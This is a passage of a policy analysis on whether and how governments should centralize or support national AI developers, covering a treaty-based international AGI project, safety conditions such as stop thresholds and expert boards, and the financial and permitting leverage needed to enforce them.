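The strongest published case for centralizing comes from the same research organization. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues for at least a short monopoly, so that the developer can slow down as AI begins to improve rapidly. Being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable at that stage, because AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. A month of delay would then produce far more of it than a month does now. A monopoly could also delay the most dangerous uses of AI and would find it easier to protect its model weights.

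This monopoly would rest on a treaty rather than subsidies. Member countries would allow training runs above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, so nobody under the treaty could overtake it during a pause. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. A national champion without such a treaty would have less protection from rivals, and a single government would control it.

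The proposal's author supports it only tentatively and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what its developers intend. Countries outside the treaty could also still race. The proposal would offer them a share of the profits and other benefits for staying below the limit, and cut off AI-related trade with those that refused.

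### Attaching conditions to support

A government could make its support for a national champion conditional on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize but describes rules that a government-run project would need. The project would define in advance which risks require it to stop. At set checkpoints, it would have to give positive evidence that continuing is safe. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse the next training run, and staff would have a protected way to object.

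A funding agreement could contain much the same terms. The government would pay in stages, and an outside evaluator would have to approve each stage. The developer has a financial reason to comply if

q × W > C

where W is the support it would lose, q is the chance that the government detects a violation and acts on it, and C is the cost of complying. If a six-week delay costs $1.2 billion and the chance is one-half, the government must be able to withhold more than $2.4 billion. The Pentagon's $200 million contracts are far too small for that. Conditions on money will therefore bind challengers more easily than leaders, although the leaders have the more dangerous models.

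Control over permits and electricity may give a government more influence over a leading developer, because withholding them can delay its projects. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the law also requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. This condition protects household electricity bills and doesn't address how AI models behave, but a legislature could attach a safety requirement in the same way. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the law.

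The known conditions on support for AI developers mostly concern goals other than safety, such as jobs in Canada and model performance in South Korea. The condition that Washington enforced most firmly in 2026 worked against safety, since the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models.

The Pentagon could carry out that threat because it had three other suppliers. A government that depends on a single company can't easily stop paying it or cancel its permits, and the company knows this. Successful support for one company therefore tends to weaken the safety conditions attached to that support, unless an independent regulator or court can enforce them.
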